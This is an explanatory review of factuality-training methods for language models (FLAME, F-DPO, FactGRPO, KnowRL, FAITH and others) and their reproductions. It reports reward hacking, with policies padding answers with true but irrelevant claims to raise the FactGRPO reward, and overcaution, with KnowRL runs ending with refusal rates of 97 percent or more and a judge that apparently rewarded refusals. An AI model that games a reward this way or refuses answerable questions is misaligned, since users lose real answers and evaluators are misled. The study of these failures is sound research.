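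The lower win rate may not be entirely due to FLAME. Lin's team had not released its reward models, so Amatya's team had the 70B model grade its own answers and used an open claim checker for the factual scores. OpenAI had also retired the original version of the judge. Amatya's team trained each stage once and can't say which of these differences mattered.

### Nearly identical summaries and two imperfect metrics

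For summaries, Ye and colleagues avoid style differences when they build the pairs. They pair the most probable summary from beam search, which develops several likely wordings in parallel, with either the second most probable one or a summary from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The two summaries usually share most of their words, so they can't differ much in length or tone. Style-Debiased DPO instead tries to cancel such differences after they arise.

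Two metrics then label each pair. SBERTScore compares the meaning of the summary with that of the source, and SummaC uses an entailment model. Because their scores are on different scales, the team looks only at which summary each metric scores higher. It keeps a pair only if the two metrics favour the same summary, which happened 63 to 73 percent of the time, and trains the summariser with ordinary DPO.

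A simple calculation shows why agreement helps. Suppose each metric picks the more faithful summary 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent:

```
both right = 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49
both wrong = 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09

share of pairs kept          = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58
share of kept labels correct = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84
```

The filter discards 42 percent of the pairs and raises label accuracy from 70 to 84 percent. But real metrics may share weaknesses. If both give higher scores to summaries that copy the source's wording, filtering by their agreement will not remove that error.

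The next table gives results for TL;DR, the Reddit dataset. AlignScore is a separate metric that estimates whether the source supports a summary. ChatGPT-4o-mini compared the overall quality of 500 summaries from each model.

| Model | AlignScore before | After training on human preferences | After DPO on metric-labelled pairs | Metric-trained win rate against the starting model | Against the human-preference model |
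|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 89.1 | Not tested | 90.9 | 40.8% | Not tested |

Reinforcement learning on people's overall preferences lowered faithfulness for all three models trained that way. Training on the metric-labelled pairs raised it for all four models, but the judge more often chose the summaries from their starting versions. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a margin of error of about 4 points, so BART and GPT-J may have tied with their starting versions. The other two models' losses are too large for that margin to explain.

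A large gain in factual consistency does not have to make summaries less preferred. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6, and its win rate was 51.4 percent. On the same dataset, DeepSeek's AlignScore rose by only 0.7 points, and it won 39 percent of comparisons.

ChatGPT's stated reasons suggest that the summaries it preferred contained more detail, while the metric-trained policies tended to leave details out. Omitting details lowers the risk of error, so some of the gain in AlignScore may come from saying less. A separate completeness score, like the one in FeedSum, would show how much.

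For BART on XSum, more similar pairs gave a higher AlignScore, with 86.6 for pairs that were 94 percent similar and 72.0 for pairs that were 35 percent similar. With an earlier method that always labels the beam-search summary as chosen, using greedy summaries as the rejected ones cut the score from 61.9 to 36.3. Beam-search summaries are more faithful on average, but when two summaries are similar, the decoding method is a poor guide to which is better.

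The agreement filter helped less consistently, raising AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowering it slightly in the other five. No people rated the summaries, and the main results report whichever of the two ways of pairing scored higher, which makes the method look a little better than it is.

### Reversing labels and adding a margin

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* corrects an existing preference dataset, Skywork. Its method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to mark each answer in a pair as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). If only the chosen answer is hallucinated, F-DPO swaps the chosen and rejected labels. The team also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors.

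The final 45,000 pairs include 20,000 in which only the rejected answer is hallucinated. In another 15,000 both answers are factual, and in 10,000 neither is. The loss adds a factual margin to ordinary DPO:

```
loss = −log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh))

m  = how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer
Δh = 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, otherwise 0
λ  = size of the factual margin, 100 in the main experiments
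```

When both answers have the same factual label, Δh is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. When the labels differ, the policy has to favour the factual answer much more strongly before the loss becomes small.

With β at 0.1, a pair's influence on training, again one minus the probability inside the logarithm, changes like this:

| Progress on the pair | Ordinary pair | Pair with a factual difference |
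|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| m = 30 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| m = 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

The factual pairs start with twice the influence of the other pairs and remain influential long after the others have little effect. Doubling λ from 50 to 100 changes little at first because the initial influence at 50 is already 0.993. This fits the team's finding that very large margins bring diminishing returns.

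GPT-4o-mini also judged the trained policies on held-out prompts. The hallucination rate is the share of answers it scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
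| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, while the same judge's helpfulness scores rose in all seven. The team chose the mixture of pairs, so this trade-off might be smaller with ordinary preference data. F-DPO scored better than standard DPO on both measures for every model. The paper also describes F-DPO's gains over the untrained models as consistent, but Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training.

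Both parts of the method helped Qwen2-7B. Swapping labels alone reduced the rate under DPO from 0.238 to 0.176, and the margin alone reduced it to 0.150. Together they brought it to 0.082.

### How far to trust the F-DPO scores

The paper attributes a small loss of helpfulness in Qwen3-8B to a conflict with factuality, but neither test shows a trade-off between the two. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, and factuality also fell, from 8.48 to 8.33. On the held-out Skywork prompts, both scores rose.

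A bigger concern is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and judged the results. It was instructed to label vague and incomplete answers as hallucinated, so the "factual" label depends on completeness as well as truth. That could explain why helpfulness improved.

The judge also seems to have rewarded refusals. When one prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, a policy trained with standard DPO complied and received a factuality score of 1, while the F-DPO policy refused and received 9. The stated reason for the low score was that the answer promoted illegal actions. If the held-out set contains many such prompts, part of the measured drop in hallucination comes from more frequent refusals.

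The gains were smaller elsewhere. Qwen2-7B's factuality score on AlpacaEval was 8.71 both before training and after F-DPO. The best evidence for a real improvement comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which are scored without an AI judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 58.5 percent with F-DPO and fell to 47.2 percent with standard DPO. The paper reports this test for only one model.

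### Rewarding supported claims directly

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use claim counts as a reward for reinforcement learning, with no preference pairs at that stage. The policy reasons at length and then answers, and a fast version of VeriScore checks the answer's claims against web search results. The reward has three terms:

```
reward = S / (1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · R

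T = number of claims in the answer
S = number of claims with support
R = 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0
```

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is close to precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. Precision alone favours very short answers, so the logarithm rewards detail. The last term is meant to keep answers helpful and relevant.

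The table compares three answers with the same precision of 60 percent, using a λ of 0.1 and leaving out the relevance term.

| Claims | Supported | S / (1 + T) | 0.1 · log(1 + S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.577 | 0.277 | 0.854 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.932 |

Even without the logarithm, the reward rises with the number of claims. If P is precision, the first term equals P · T / (1 + T), which approaches P as T grows. Amatya and colleagues note that the released code sets λ to 0, so only this weaker incentive to add claims remains. After 25 claims, adding more raises the reward very little.

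Chen and colleagues report that the error rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks, while the number of supported claims rose by 23 percent. An AI judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's more than half the time. If these results hold up, the trained policy's answers were both more accurate and more often preferred.

### True claims that don't answer the question

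Padding an answer with easy facts raises the reward more than writing more at the same precision, because easy facts also raise precision. Suppose a biography of an obscure person has ten claims, four of them supported. The first term of its reward is 4/11, or 0.36. If the policy adds ten true statements about the person's profession, the term becomes 14/21, or 0.67, a gain of 0.30. The released code sets μ to 0.1, so losing the relevance bonus would lower the reward by at most 0.1.

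Chen and colleagues saw this in early experiments. When a policy was asked who Leon Wildes was, its answer identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Amatya's team found similar answers when they trained a model with the same method, which they call FactGRPO. When the policy was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, its answer stated that it had no information on him and then explained what garden designers do. The first term for this answer was 0.93.

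That answer came from a run that mistakenly omitted the relevance term. A second run with the full reward behaved much the same, and in both runs the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

It is less certain that the reward caused the padding. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies, but in up to 46 percent of those from other policies that wrote long answers. When Amatya and colleagues filtered such claims out, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies (4 for FactGRPO, 7 for the untrained model) and by 11 to 15 points on other factual instructions (15 for FactGRPO, 13 for the untrained model).

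The formula clearly rewards padding, but this short training run gives little evidence that a policy learns to exploit it. The drops are probably also overstated, because human checkers agreed with almost all of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one.

### Five methods on one benchmark

The reproduction also compares FLAME and FactGRPO with three other methods, all trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

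- FactAlign uses claim checks to mark answers and single sentences as good or bad, then trains the policy with KTO.
- KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, along with rewards for format and for supported facts in the reasoning.
- FAITH puts an estimate of whether the policy knows the answer into the prompt, then trains the policy with PPO against an explicit reward model.

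The table gives results for 490 biographies and for 817 TruthfulQA questions that the policies answered in their own words.

| Training | Biography precision | Precision without irrelevant claims | F1@20 without irrelevant claims | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
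| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

Across the benchmark as a whole, only two of the main results improved significantly on the untrained model. They were FAITH's filtered precision, which comes from its three-word biographies, and FactGRPO's filtered F1@20. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 was no longer significant when the team raised the target from 20 claims to 23.

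FAITH and FactGRPO also lost about 25 and 18 points on TruthfulQA. Most of the loss occurred before reinforcement learning, since their accuracy had already fallen to 16.5 and 23.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning. FAITH's fine-tuning data consists of very short answers, and FactGRPO's trains the policy to use a format that it rarely followed on these questions.

In every method with a separate supervised stage, training after that stage changed accuracy on short questions by less than 1 point and precision on long answers by less than 3 points. The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning made little difference.

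KnowRL's reward shows how a reasonable-looking rule can go wrong. If the policy has a probability p of answering correctly, the correctness part of its expected reward is

```
attempt: 2 · p − 1 · (1 − p) = 3p − 1
decline: 1
```

Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if 3p − 1 is greater than 1, so p must exceed two thirds. On hard questions, the policy gets the most reward by declining. Four of the team's five training runs ended with refusal rates of 97 percent or more. The fifth, which began with supervised fine-tuning and used a low learning rate, kept its refusal rate near 0.2 percent.

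### How much the reproductions can rule out

These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they appear in the table, because the team trained each method only once and updated small add-on adapters rather than all the model's parameters. The team also trained FactGRPO for about 400 steps, roughly a tenth of the published number, and ran FAITH without its final stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text.

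The common test also did not follow FLAME's main rule, which is to fine-tune the policy on its own answers to factual questions. The 8B model learned instead from answers written by Llama 2 70B. Given the results of FLAME's pilot study, facts unfamiliar to the smaller model could have reduced the benefit.

FactAlign looks better when tested on its developers' own model. On 190 prompts, that model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting version (95 percent interval, 1.3 to 4.2). It made 19 percent fewer unsupported claims and 6 percent more supported ones. When Amatya's team applied the method to a smaller model without the general-purpose preference data, the score fell by 2.6 points. The general-purpose data may therefore matter as much as the factual labels.

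The five methods did not include F-DPO or the metric-labelled summary pairs, and the benchmark measures factuality without a supplied source. Its results therefore can't confirm or refute the faithfulness gains that Ye and colleagues report.

The measurements are also unstable. VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from the same answer less than half the time, and it counted repeated claims separately. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although FAITH and FactGRPO still did badly.

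The choice of evidence even affects whether any method helped. FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision on biographies than the untrained model when checked against web search results, but higher precision when checked against Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues found FactGRPO's lead in the Wikipedia check statistically significant.
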